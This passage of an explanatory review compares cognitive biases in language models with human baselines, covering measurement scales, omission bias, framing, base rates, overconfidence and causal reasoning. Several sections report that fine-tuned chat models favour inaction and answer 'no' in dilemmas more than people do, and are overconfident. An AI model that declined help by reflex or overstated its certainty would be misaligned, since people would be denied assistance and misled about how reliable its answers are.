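# Do language models' stronger-than-human and weaker-than-human biases come from one process or several?

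## Measuring a model's bias against a human baseline

Cognitive biases are systematic errors of judgement and choice, which psychologists have catalogued in people since the early 1970s. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show many of the same biases on the same tests. Some are stronger than in people, some are weaker, and a few go in the opposite direction. One cause might produce all of them, or each bias might have its own cause. To find out which, researchers first have to define "stronger" and "weaker".

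### Four examples of cognitive bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgement or choice caused by something that should not matter, or a systematic departure from a stated norm such as probability theory. In anchoring, for example, people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. People first asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres give higher estimates of its length than people first asked whether it is longer than 500 kilometres.

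Framing is the effect of wording when the facts stay the same. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, give the example of two treatments, one described as having a 10% mortality rate and the other a 90% survival rate. Most people lean towards the second, even though the outcomes are identical.

Base-rate neglect means judging a case by the evidence at hand and ignoring how common such cases are. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of those who have it but gives a false alarm for 10% of those who do not. Among 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 who are ill test positive, as do 990 of the 9,900 who are well. A positive result therefore means illness in 90 of 1,080 cases, or 8.33%. An answer of "about 90%" ignores the 1% base rate. Jhang (2026) gives language models problems with these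 figures in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*.

Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting, even when acting would cause less harm. Dentella and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians unless it turns and hits one instead. A system with this bias would stay on course and hit the three.

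### How a model arrives at an answer

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the network's internal weights until it predicts well across a very large body of text, mostly written by people. In fine-tuning, they train it further to follow instructions and give replies that human raters prefer. Either stage could pass human biases on to the model or change them. To produce an answer, software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1, an option with a probability of 0.55 comes up in about 55 of 100 fresh runs. At temperature 0, the most likely option comes up every time. This is the extreme case of sharpening, which makes likely answers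 more likely and unlikely ones rarer.

Temperature affects any measurement of bias. If a frame raises the probability of one of two options from 0.45 to 0.55, repeated runs of the same model will show a shift of 10 percentage points at temperature 1 and 100 points at temperature 0. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, sampled each question ten times at temperature 1, while Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, used 0.7.

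### The bias effect and the ratio R

The basic measurement is a small experiment. A researcher asks a question without the biasing element (the control) and with it (the treatment), and takes the difference:

B = average answer under treatment − average answer under control

The sign convention makes B positive when the shift goes in the direction usual in people. B is the bias effect. The same measurement on people gives the human baseline, and dividing one by the other puts the model on a human scale:

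R = B(model) / B(human)

An R above 1 is amplification, where the model's bias is in the same direction as the human bias but larger. An R between 0 and 1 is attenuation, where it is in the same direction but smaller. An R near 0 means the bias is absent, and an R below 0 is a reversal, where the model's bias is opposite to the usual human direction.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 30 biases, includes an anchoring item in which a manager must allocate between 0% and 100% of a budget. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. As an invented example, suppose people choose 40% on average without the anchor and 52% with it, so B(human) is 12. A model that moves from 50% to 68% has a B of 18 and an R of 18/12, or 1.5. If it moved only to 53%, R would be 0.25, and if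 it moved down to 44%, away from the anchor, R would be −0.5. The model starts 10 points above the human average, but this doesn't affect B or R. That gap is not evidence of anchoring and may come from a response style, which is a habit of answering a certain way whatever the question says.

When a bias is a violation of a norm, the answer the norm prescribes replaces the control. In the conjunction fallacy, for example, people rate two events together as more likely than one of the two alone, which probability theory forbids. Jhang cites work by Imannezhad and colleagues (2026) in which OpenAI's GPT-5 broke this rule in 18.8% of its judgements and people broke it in 58.5% of theirs, which gives an R of 0.32.

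The ratio R is unreliable when the human effect is close to zero. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) put six choice problems to 1,648 people through a chatbot, then had several language models simulate the participants. One investment problem tested status quo bias, the tendency to favor whichever option is presented as the current state of affairs. People showed little of it. In one condition, their effect was 0.08 in Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two proportions that cannot exceed 3.14, and the margin of error included zero. GPT-4.1, told to be highly susceptible to biases, scored 2.77. R is therefore about 34, but a slightly different sample of people could have produced 15 or −100.

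Omission bias raises the same difficulty. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in which people answered questions about helping others. They chose the altruistic option around half the time, whether or not it required action. Four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none. The models' effect is close to 50 percentage points, and the human effect is close to zero. The models have the larger bias on these questions, but because the human effect is so small, it is better to report both effects and leave out the ratio.

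### The verdict can depend on the scale

R also changes with the units of B. Suppose a frame raises the share of people choosing an option from 50% to 70%, and raises the rate at which a model chooses it from 90% to 98%. The model's shift is smaller in percentage points, 8 against 20, but larger as a share of the possible increase, 80% (8 of 10 points) against 40% (20 of 50).

Log-odds account for this. The log-odds of an event with probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). In these units, people move from 0 to 0.85, and the model moves from 2.20 to 3.89. Cohen's h, the difference between the two values of 2·arcsin(√p), also stretches the ends of the scale, but less than log-odds do.

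| Scale | People, 50% to 70% | Model, 90% to 98% | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Cohen's h | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.9 |
| Log-odds | 0.85 | 1.69 | 2.0 |

The same pair of results therefore shows clear attenuation, near equality or a doubling, depending on the scale. The right scale depends on the question. Percentage points suit a question about consequences, such as how many more patients would end up with the worse treatment. There is a case for log-odds when the question is about causes inside the model, because a network's last layer computes scores, and at temperature 1 the difference between two options' scores is the log-odds of one against the other. Adding a constant to that difference changes the percentage a lot near 50% but only a little near 0% or 100%. The direction of a shift is much safer to report than its size, because an increase on one of these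 scales is an increase on all of them. On a single item, a change of units can therefore overturn a finding of amplification but not a finding of reversal.

Quantities with no upper limit, such as lengths and prices, need another treatment. Jhang sets a high anchor at 1.5 times the true value and a low one at the true value divided by 1.5, and computes

[ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

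If the true value is 300, the anchors are 450 and 200. Estimates of 330 and 270 differ by 0.20 in natural logarithms, and the anchors differ by 0.81, so the ratio is 0.20/0.81, or about 0.25. A ratio of 0 would mean the anchors had no pull, and 1 would mean the estimates shifted as much as the anchors did.

Many psychologists divide a shift by the standard deviation of the answers, which introduces another distortion. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that models' answers often vary less than people's. Suppose people and a model both shift by 10 points, but the standard deviation is 20 points among people and 5 across the model's runs. The standardised effects are then 0.5 and 2, so R is 4 even though the shifts are identical.

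### Three yardsticks

Claims that a model is "biased", "less biased" or "human-like" can compare it with a rational norm, with the usual direction of the bias in people, or with a matched human sample. Researchers often shift from one of these standards to another.

A rational norm is the answer that logic, probability theory or expected value prescribes. It is used to measure error, but even when the norm is clear, there is more than one way to score the error. Jhang scores base-rate problems by how steeply the log-odds of the answers rise with the log-odds of the base rate (the correct slope is 1), and by the average distance from the correct probability. The two scores can disagree. With the test described above, base rates of 1%, 10% and 30% call for answers of 8%, 50% and 79%. Someone who always triples the correct odds would answer 21%, 75% and 92%. The slope is still 1, so this person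 does not neglect base rates, but the answers are off by an average of 17 percentage points.

The choice of norm is also open to dispute. Dentella and colleagues argue that correcting a bias requires deciding what the right answer is, and that a physician may have good reason to present a treatment in positive terms, given the alternatives. This objection applies to framing and moral dilemmas, but much less to the disease test, where arithmetic determines the right answer.

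Another standard is direction, meaning whether a model's answers shift the way people's usually do. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, 2025) reports "bias-consistent" behaviour in 17.8% to 57.3% of instances across 45 models. Without the corresponding figure for people, a rate of 40% could mean that a model's bias is stronger or weaker than theirs. Kraishan records both the direction and the size of each shift for seven models, on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive values are in the human direction. Anchoring averaged +0.16 and framing −0.34. These averages support calling anchoring "present" and framing "reversed", but the study had no human participants, so we can't use it to determine whether the models anchor more than people do. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, also went against the human direction, with an average of −0.59. But Kraishan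 points out that an agent maximising expected value would make the same choices on these items, so this large departure from the human pattern may not be an error by the standard of rational choice.

Language models often show effects in the same direction as humans do. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications of dozens of psychological experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. It treats as uncertain whether a model's data would lead to the same conclusions as human data under the same statistical tests.

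Establishing that a model amplifies or attenuates a human bias requires B(human), which only a matched human sample supplies. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, complain that researchers tend to call models' biases "human-like" without offering any measure that applies to both. Their complaint is about social biases such as gender stereotypes, but it applies here too. Matching means using the same items, the same answer format and, as far as possible, the same instructions, which are the hardest to match. In a budget problem from Pilli and Nallur, people who had just been through a demanding dialogue showed a status quo effect of 0.79 in Cohen's h. GPT-4.1 scored 0.89 (1.1 times the human effect) when its prompt called it a participant in a research study, 0.60 (0.8 times) when the prompt called it a human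 participant and asked for natural answers, and 2.78 (3.5 times) when the prompt told it to be susceptible to biases. The margins of error around the two lower scores overlap the human one, so the apparent flip from amplification to attenuation may be noise, but the jump to 3.5 times is not. In all three cases the model was playing a participant, which is a different task from answering as itself.

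Even when the items are well matched, people and the model can differ in what they know. People anchor on questions whose answers they do not know, whereas a model may have learned the answer from its training text. Jhang notes that a model which knows the exact answer may reasonably ignore both anchors, so a low score can reflect knowledge rather than resistance to anchoring. An R of 1 also does not prove that the model's individual answers resemble people's. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) points out that two samples can show a similar average effect while their members give quite different answers.

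### Memorised items, old baselines and repeated samples

According to *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), models' training text contains detailed descriptions of the classic studies that researchers repeat on them, including the expected results. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) gives direct evidence of recognition for personality questionnaires, where GPT-4o could name the published inventory that an item came from and the trait it measures. A model that recognises a textbook problem might recite the correct solution, which would look like a weaker-than-human bias, or reproduce the famous result, which could look like a stronger-than-human one.

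The usual remedy is to rewrite the items. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* compares the textbook version of each task with a version that has the same structure but invented content, and uses the gap to measure how much the model's answers depend on memorised surface detail. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) changes names, contexts and numbers, but takes its human benchmark from earlier published studies, whose participants never saw the altered items. Collecting human answers to the new items would solve both the memorisation problem and this mismatch, but it would require another experiment.

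Published human baselines can also disagree. Psychologists express loss aversion as a coefficient, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, with 1 meaning no bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih list three meta-analyses that put the human average at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. They measured 1.09 for GPT-4o when it had no scientific paper to go on. Counting only the excess over 1, R is about 0.1 by the highest human estimate, 0.3 by the middle one and 1.3 by the lowest. The last ratio again has a near-zero denominator, since a coefficient of 1.07 did not differ reliably from 1. Still, whether GPT-4o is less loss-averse than people depends here almost entirely on which human estimate is used. Measurements of models also become outdated. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that the latest commercial models no longer made the errors that earlier studies had reported on classic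 tests.

Studies also differ in what they count as a participant. Yechiam and Tarabeih count each of 100 fresh sessions with a model as one person. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) objects that repeated runs may be independent draws from one model's answers, but they are not independent in the way that different people are, so counting them as people makes the margin of error too narrow. A hundred runs measure precisely how one model responds to one wording, but not how it would respond to another. Kraishan made 12,350 calls to seven models but treated the 30 test items as the independent units, which left five for each bias. With so few items, even the large reversal of loss aversion is uncertain. All seven models leaned the same way, but results varied so much across the five items that the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to +0.03.

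## Which biases are stronger and which weaker than in people

Language models show a stronger omission bias than people in moral dilemmas, and they are far more overconfident about answers they are unsure of. They neglect base rates less than people do and are better at treating independent causes as independent. The framing effect ranges from almost twice the human size to a reversal, depending on the model and the question. The quality of the evidence varies. People and models answered the same questions on moral dilemmas, confidence and causal reasoning, but for medical and business decisions, researchers compared models with people in older experiments. For newer models, Kraishan's study gives only the direction and size of each shift.

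### Moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*) gave 22 problems to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several language models. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, according to Dolan (2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). They either gave advice or answered as a person would. Thirteen problems were moral dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

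In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more often than people did. This held whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so strict rule-following can't explain it. In the group problems, the models were more altruistic than people, which is a difference in the average answer, not a bias effect. The models also showed omission bias in these problems, with an effect of nearly 50 percentage points.

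A second study, with 474 people, found another bias, towards answering "no". 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias says no when asked whether to leave the call to help, then contradicts itself by saying no when asked whether to stay on the call. Researchers need to test both wordings because answering "no" to "Do you leave the call?" also means choosing inaction, so that question alone can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Most of the models had both preferences.

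The third study used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts and had 491 human participants. On average, people's answers to the two wordings differed by 4.6 percentage points, while the four models' gaps ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. According to Dolan, people showed no omission bias on these dilemmas, although the models did. "Amplification" therefore fits the first study, where the models exceeded a human tendency, but not the third, where people hardly showed the bias and a ratio of model bias to human bias would mean little.

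The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. Neither bias appeared in the pretrained version, which had no fine-tuning, or in Centaur, which researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Something in chatbot training therefore probably produces these biases, since fine-tuning alone is not enough. Their appearing together is only weak evidence of a common cause, because chatbot training changes many things at once and this comparison covers one family of models. The biases may also occur separately, since in an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, GPT-4o was the only model that did not lean towards "no".

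### What is behind the bias towards "no"

A model's yes-or-no answer can reflect its verdict, a preference for one of the two words, and the order in which they appear. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these influences in ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Each model said whether it approved of a course of action and, in a separate trial, whether it opposed that action. "Yes" came first in half of the trials and "no" in the other half. Huang scored the bias towards "yes" from −1 to +1, where −1 means the model answers "no" to both questions every time.

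With "yes" printed first and reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91. Huang splits this into −0.70 for a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 for a preference for whichever option came last. With "no" printed first, the two preferences would work against each other, and the score would be −0.49. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which verdict. Sonnet 4.5 now had no reliable preference for affirming or denying (+0.04), which suggests that its apparent moral reluctance is mostly a response style.

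GPT-5.6-Luna, with its reasoning off, had the opposite profile. Its ordinary yes-no score was −0.08, too close to zero to count as a bias, but with neutral labels it leaned towards affirming whatever the question proposed, by +0.42. An ordinary yes-no test would rank Sonnet 4.5 among the most biased of these models and Luna among the least, and would not detect that Luna tends to agree with both versions of a question. Some newer models therefore have a different bias from the one towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found, so that bias is not a fixed property of language models. Huang used human answers only as background, so these scores can't show whether the newer models are more biased than people.

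Formatting affects other moral comparisons as well. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgements. Giving people and models identical questions does not solve this, because a habit only the model has can still affect the comparison. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* kept the exact wording, options and rating scale from earlier human studies for its main analysis, and separately checked the effects of order and labels.

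One way around the problem is to remove the fixed options. Huang had models state their decisions in their own words, then had a second model classify them. The results agreed well with the models' ratings on numerical scales (median correlation 0.87). Omission bias could be measured this way in both people and models, which would show how much of the difference between them remains without a yes-no format.

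### Confidence

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, measured overconfidence, the gap between how often someone expects to be right and how often they are. They generated yes-or-no reasoning questions that were unlikely to be in the models' training text, and asked for an answer and the probability that it was correct. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2. People recruited through the online platform Prolific each answered ten questions from a subset of 2,000.

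People expected to be right 70% of the time and were right 66% of the time, so they were overconfident by 4 points. All five models were more overconfident than people, although GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people and o1 was slightly more accurate. Confidence exceeded accuracy by about 20 points for o1, the least overconfident model, and by about 60 points for GPT-3.5. The models expressed similar confidence, so their overconfidence differed mainly because their accuracy did.

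The averages don't show how overconfidence changes with certainty. When people were completely certain, they were right only 81% of the time, which makes them overconfident by 19 points. The three most accurate models were about as overconfident when they were certain, but they became more overconfident than people as their certainty fell. For each 10-point drop in stated confidence, accuracy fell by about 25 points for GPT-4o and o1 and about 15 for Llama 3.1, but only about 5 for people.

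If a person and GPT-4o are both right 81% of the time when they claim to be 100% sure, then at 90% confidence the person would be right about 76% of the time and the model about 56%. The person would be overconfident by 14 points and the model by 34. R, the ratio of the model's overconfidence to the person's, therefore rises from 1 to about 2.4 on the same kind of question, simply because both are less sure. People were slightly underconfident when they gave themselves a 50% chance of being right, since they were right 54% of the time. Nearly 35% of all human answers were at this confidence level, which helps explain why people's average overconfidence is so low.

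Sun and colleagues suggest that models lack a sense of what is missing from their training text. A person may recognise the name of a Roman emperor and remember knowing little about Roman history, but a model, on this account, has nothing to flag the gap. The study did not test this idea, which would explain overconfidence on unfamiliar questions but not a preference for inaction in moral dilemmas.

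### Reasoning about causes

Models were less biased than people on a set of causal problems. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 university students who had answered the same 11 tasks for a 2017 study. In each task, two independent causes, such as rain and a sprinkler, can each produce the same effect, such as a wet lawn. The participant learns whether some of these three things are present and estimates the probability of another, from 0 to 100.

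If the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was on, rain becomes less likely than if the sprinkler was off, because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass. This is called explaining away. Its size is the difference between two probabilities:

P(rain, given a wet lawn and the sprinkler off) − P(rain, given a wet lawn and the sprinkler on)

People typically explain away too little. The students' difference was only about 0.1, much smaller than most models'. People also tend to treat independent causes as linked. Before anyone has looked at the lawn, learning that the sprinkler is on should not change the estimated chance of rain. A change violates the Markov condition. The students made this error, while most models' estimates barely changed and only a minority resembled the students'.

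The first of these differences may come partly from how people and models read the problem. The tasks did not specify how reliably each cause works, or whether anything else could produce the effect. Dettki and colleagues therefore fitted each set of answers with a formula in which the probability of the effect is

1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

when both causes are present. The terms m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes, and b is the probability that something unmentioned produces the effect. When a cause is absent, its term drops out. Most models' answers fitted strong causes and little outside influence, whereas the students' answers left more room for unmentioned factors.

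How much people should explain away depends on how reliably each cause works and how often something else wets the lawn. When each cause is present half the time, the difference should be 0.5 if both causes always work and nothing else can wet the lawn. It should be only about 0.15 if each cause works 60% of the time and something else wets the lawn 30% of the time. Someone who has a hose or heavy dew in mind could therefore explain away almost as little as the students did without being wrong. This doesn't excuse the Markov errors, because the tasks presented the causes as independent, and the formula keeps them independent whatever the value of b. The models' advantage is therefore clearer on Markov errors than on explaining away.

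Memorised examples are unlikely to explain the result. When Dettki and colleagues replaced the variable names with random strings of characters, most models still explained away more than people and made few Markov errors. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt made Markov errors more common, but still less common than in people. Human participants saw neither the random names nor the added text, so the matched comparison covers only the original stories.

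### Medical advice

*Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024) tested ten biases in medical recommendations, mainly with GPT-4. The model was prompted to answer as 500 clinicians who differed in specialty, experience, gender and location, and each simulated clinician was given two versions of a short case for every bias (described in Petrova, 2025, *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*). GPT-4 showed nine of the ten biases, usually more strongly than clinicians had in earlier research.

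GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery 75% of the time when the results of the operation were given as survival rates, and 12% of the time when the same results were given as mortality rates. The gap is 63 percentage points, against 34 among physicians in earlier studies, so R is about 1.9. Hindsight had an even larger effect. GPT-4 rated the same emergency treatment as inappropriate in 85% of cases if the patient later died, and in none if the patient recovered. The order of the facts also mattered, as GPT-4 always listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis if the case opened with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time if it opened with the patient's chronic lung disease.

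Base-rate neglect was the exception. When GPT-4 interpreted a positive screening test, it corrected for false positives 94% of the time in one version and 93% in the other. Clinicians in earlier studies often got this kind of problem wrong.

Changing the invented clinician's background made little difference, so the 500 answers amount to repeated runs of one model, and the study tested each bias with only one case. The results also depend a lot on the model. In a smaller test, Google's Gemini-1.0-Pro showed no framing effect on the lung cancer case. On a case about giving in to pressure, it ordered a test less often when someone requested it, the opposite of the usual human bias. *AI biases work* (2024), a set of workplace experiments, also found some biases opposite to the human ones.

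### Business decisions

In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, Chen, Kirshner and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases. They gave the models classic problems from psychology, then rewrote each one as a decision about inventory and again as another kind of business decision. Each model answered each version 30 times, and the human figures for comparison came from the original experiments. The models showed the same bias as people in almost half of the experiments and differed from people in the rest.

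The models' clearest advantage over people was again in using base rates. One problem describes a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a 5% false positive rate. The chance that someone with a positive result is ill is about 2%. At Harvard Medical School, 11 of 60 respondents gave this answer, and the average estimate was 56%. GPT-4 was right every time, including on two business versions of the problem, so it is less likely that it was just recalling a famous answer. It also avoided the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent.

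On other problems, GPT-4 was more biased than people. In a test of the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it, 50% of students bought a raffle ticket for $2, while 76% of those who already had one refused to sell it for that price, a difference of 26 percentage points. GPT-4 always kept a ticket it owned and almost never bought one, so its effect was close to 100 points. The comparison is inexact because Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 the chance of winning, which the students did not know. Wording also made a large difference. In one of the business versions, GPT-4 chose to buy 73% of the time, which cut its effect to 27 points, about the size of the original human effect, although no one tested people on this version.

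In one test of confirmation bias, participants choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. People tend to choose cards that could support the rule and overlook the one that could disprove it. In the original experiment, 12 of the 18 people (67%) gave a typical biased answer. Live Science's *AI is just as overconfident and biased as humans can be* quotes the paper as reporting that GPT-4 "always gave biased responses". That is 1.5 times the human rate, but the human figure is imprecise because it comes from only 18 people. The other six people also answered incorrectly but made different mistakes, so GPT-4's errors were more uniform than people's but no more frequent.

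A well-known framing problem gave almost the reverse of the lung cancer result. It concerns a disease expected to kill 600 people. When a programme was described as saving 200 of them for certain, 72% of people chose it over a gamble with the same expected outcome. When the same programme was described in terms of the 400 who would certainly die, only 22% chose it. GPT-4 preferred the certain option under both wordings, with no systematic difference between them.

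That preference for certainty could hide a framing effect, because a frame changes a percentage very little when it is already near 100%. The same preference helps explain why GPT-4 seems to share a human bias when the outcomes are gains but reverse it when they are losses. Offered $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, most people take the certain money, and so did GPT-4 in the classic version. When the amounts are losses, 92% of people gamble, but GPT-4 chose the certain loss. However, GPT-4 did not always prefer certainty, since it preferred the gamble for gains in one business version.

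### Six biases in newer models

On most biases, the seven models that Kraishan tested tended to shift their answers in the opposite direction from the usual human one. The models were all from 2025 or later and came from the Claude, OpenAI GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The 30 test items were management problems from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, and each answer was a point on a scale of 7 or 11 options. The score is the average shift caused by the biasing element, divided by the largest possible shift. For example, if an anchor moves the average answer from option 5 to option 6.6 on an 11-point scale, the shift is 1.6 out of a possible 10 steps, so the score is +0.16.

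| Bias | Mean score | 95% interval | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | 0.037 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | 0.010 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | 0.256 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | 0.227 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | 0.197 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | 0.256 |

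Escalation of commitment is the tendency to invest more in a course of action because of what has already been invested in it. Availability is the tendency to judge something likely because examples come easily to mind. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and the correction accounts for testing six biases at once.

Only anchoring, which ran in the human direction, and framing, which ran in the opposite direction, were statistically significant at the 0.05 level. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation were negative in all seven models, but the evidence that they would stay negative on other problems is weaker. Availability was close to zero and slightly positive in one model. The agreement between models is striking because four companies trained them, but with only five problems per bias, all seven could be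 reacting to the same peculiarity in those problems.

The study had no human participants, so it relies on the benchmark's human direction for each problem, which is based on the research literature. If people also shifted the "wrong" way on the five framing problems, the models' reversal would come from the problems and would not be a difference between models and people. Malberg and colleagues reported that older models answered in the human direction on the same benchmark. Kraishan points out that the two studies used different models, selections of problems and scoring, so it is impossible to tell from the data which of these caused the change.

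### Longer reasoning did not reduce these biases

Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive judgement that slower thinking can correct. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this worked like slow thinking in people, longer reasoning should shrink the biases. Kraishan tested this by requesting limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning, and counted the tokens each model used.

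The token limits did not always work. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no reasoning to averages of 437, 575 and 620 tokens. GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 tokens at every setting above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 could not be run without reasoning, and more than half of their calls at the 1,024-token setting went over the limit. Claude therefore gives the best test of gradually increasing reasoning, but only up to a few hundred tokens.

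Within these ranges, no model's biases reliably became smaller as its reasoning grew longer. Shifts were 0.031 larger on average in reasoning models than in the versions without reasoning, a difference small enough to be chance. In Claude and GPT-5.1, more reasoning went with scores slightly further in the direction opposite to people's. Counting only human-like answers could make this look like an improvement, although the scores were moving away from zero.

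Telling models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring a little more. Anchoring fell on all five problems, by 0.015 on average, but this is only about a tenth of the original effect and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). General warnings also seem to do little. In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) told a GPT model to keep cognitive biases in mind while it answered ten medical cases. Its answers were 50% longer and mentioned biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%.

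### Which differences are secure

In this table, "older studies" means that the human figures come from earlier experiments.

| Bias | Models compared with people | Models tested | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission bias | Stronger | Four chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | Matched sample |
| Bias towards "no" | Stronger; little or none in people | Most of the same four | Matched sample |
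| Overconfidence | Stronger, especially when less certain | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Matched sample |
| Too little explaining away | Weaker | Most of 20+ models | Matched sample |
| Linking independent causes | Weaker | Most of 20+ models | Matched sample and norm |
| Base-rate neglect | Weaker or absent | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Norm and older studies |
| Endowment effect | Stronger or similar, depending on wording | GPT-4 | Older studies |
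| Framing, lung cancer | Stronger in GPT-4, absent in Gemini | GPT-4, Gemini-1.0-Pro | Older studies |
| Framing, disease outbreak | Absent | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Older studies |
| Framing, management | Reversed | Seven newer models | Usual human direction |
| Anchoring | Same direction; relative size unknown | Seven newer models | Usual human direction |
| Loss aversion | Probably reversed | Seven newer models | Usual human direction |

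The stronger omission bias is well supported for the chat models that Cheung and colleagues tested, because it appeared in comparisons with three separate groups of people and on different sets of dilemmas. The lower rate of Markov errors is also well supported, since it holds for most of the more than 20 models tested and persists when the names are changed. GPT-4's advantage on base rates is well supported for standard problems with stated figures, because two research groups found it independently and the right answer can be calculated. The overconfidence finding rests on a good comparison with people, but all five models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

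The comparison with people is least settled for framing. GPT-4 showed a framing effect almost twice as large as people's when it played a doctor, but none in the disease outbreak problem. Whether the bias is stronger or weaker than in people can therefore depend on the task, even when the model has the same name. Sun and colleagues mention related work that found strong framing effects in every model tested, with weaker effects in larger and newer ones. Kraishan's reversal might continue that trend, or it might come from the five problems. The simplest way to find out would be to give those problems to people.

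Model age matters for other biases too. In 2023, GPT-4 committed the conjunction fallacy much more often than expected from random answers, whereas GPT-5 later did so about a third as often as people. Knipper also found that larger models gave up to 39.5% fewer biased answers, and that more specific prompts reduced biased answers by up to 14.9%. So if one study finds a strong bias in an old model and another finds a weak one in a new model on a different task, the two results can't show that the biases have different causes.

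## Whether a model behaves like an averaged human

The simplest explanation of biases in language models is that people have biases and models learned from people. On this view a model is an averaged human, whose answers reproduce or summarise the pooled answers of many people. The argument goes like this:

1. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text that people wrote.
2. A model that predicts this text well gives each possible answer to a question about the same probability as people do.
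3. A frame or an anchor therefore shifts the model's answers as much as it shifts people's on average.

If a model behaved like an averaged human, R, the ratio of the model's bias effect to the human one, would be 1 for every bias. But chat models have a stronger omission bias than people, and most models make fewer Markov errors. This may not rule out the idea, because a small change to what is meant by an average can make some biases stronger and others weaker.

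In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, Lin (2024) rejects the idea that a model behaves like an averaged human as "the average human fallacy" and attributes it to researchers who want to replace human participants with models. Some striking correlations do support their view. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study by Dillion and others in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

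### Human text is not a sample of human answers

A pretrained model predicts the next words in a text, which differs from predicting how a person would answer. On a web page, the text after a probability puzzle might be a reader's guess, an answer key, or a textbook passage on why most people get it wrong. The model's probabilities mix all of these in proportions that depend on the wording of the prompt, so there is no single average for the model to reproduce.

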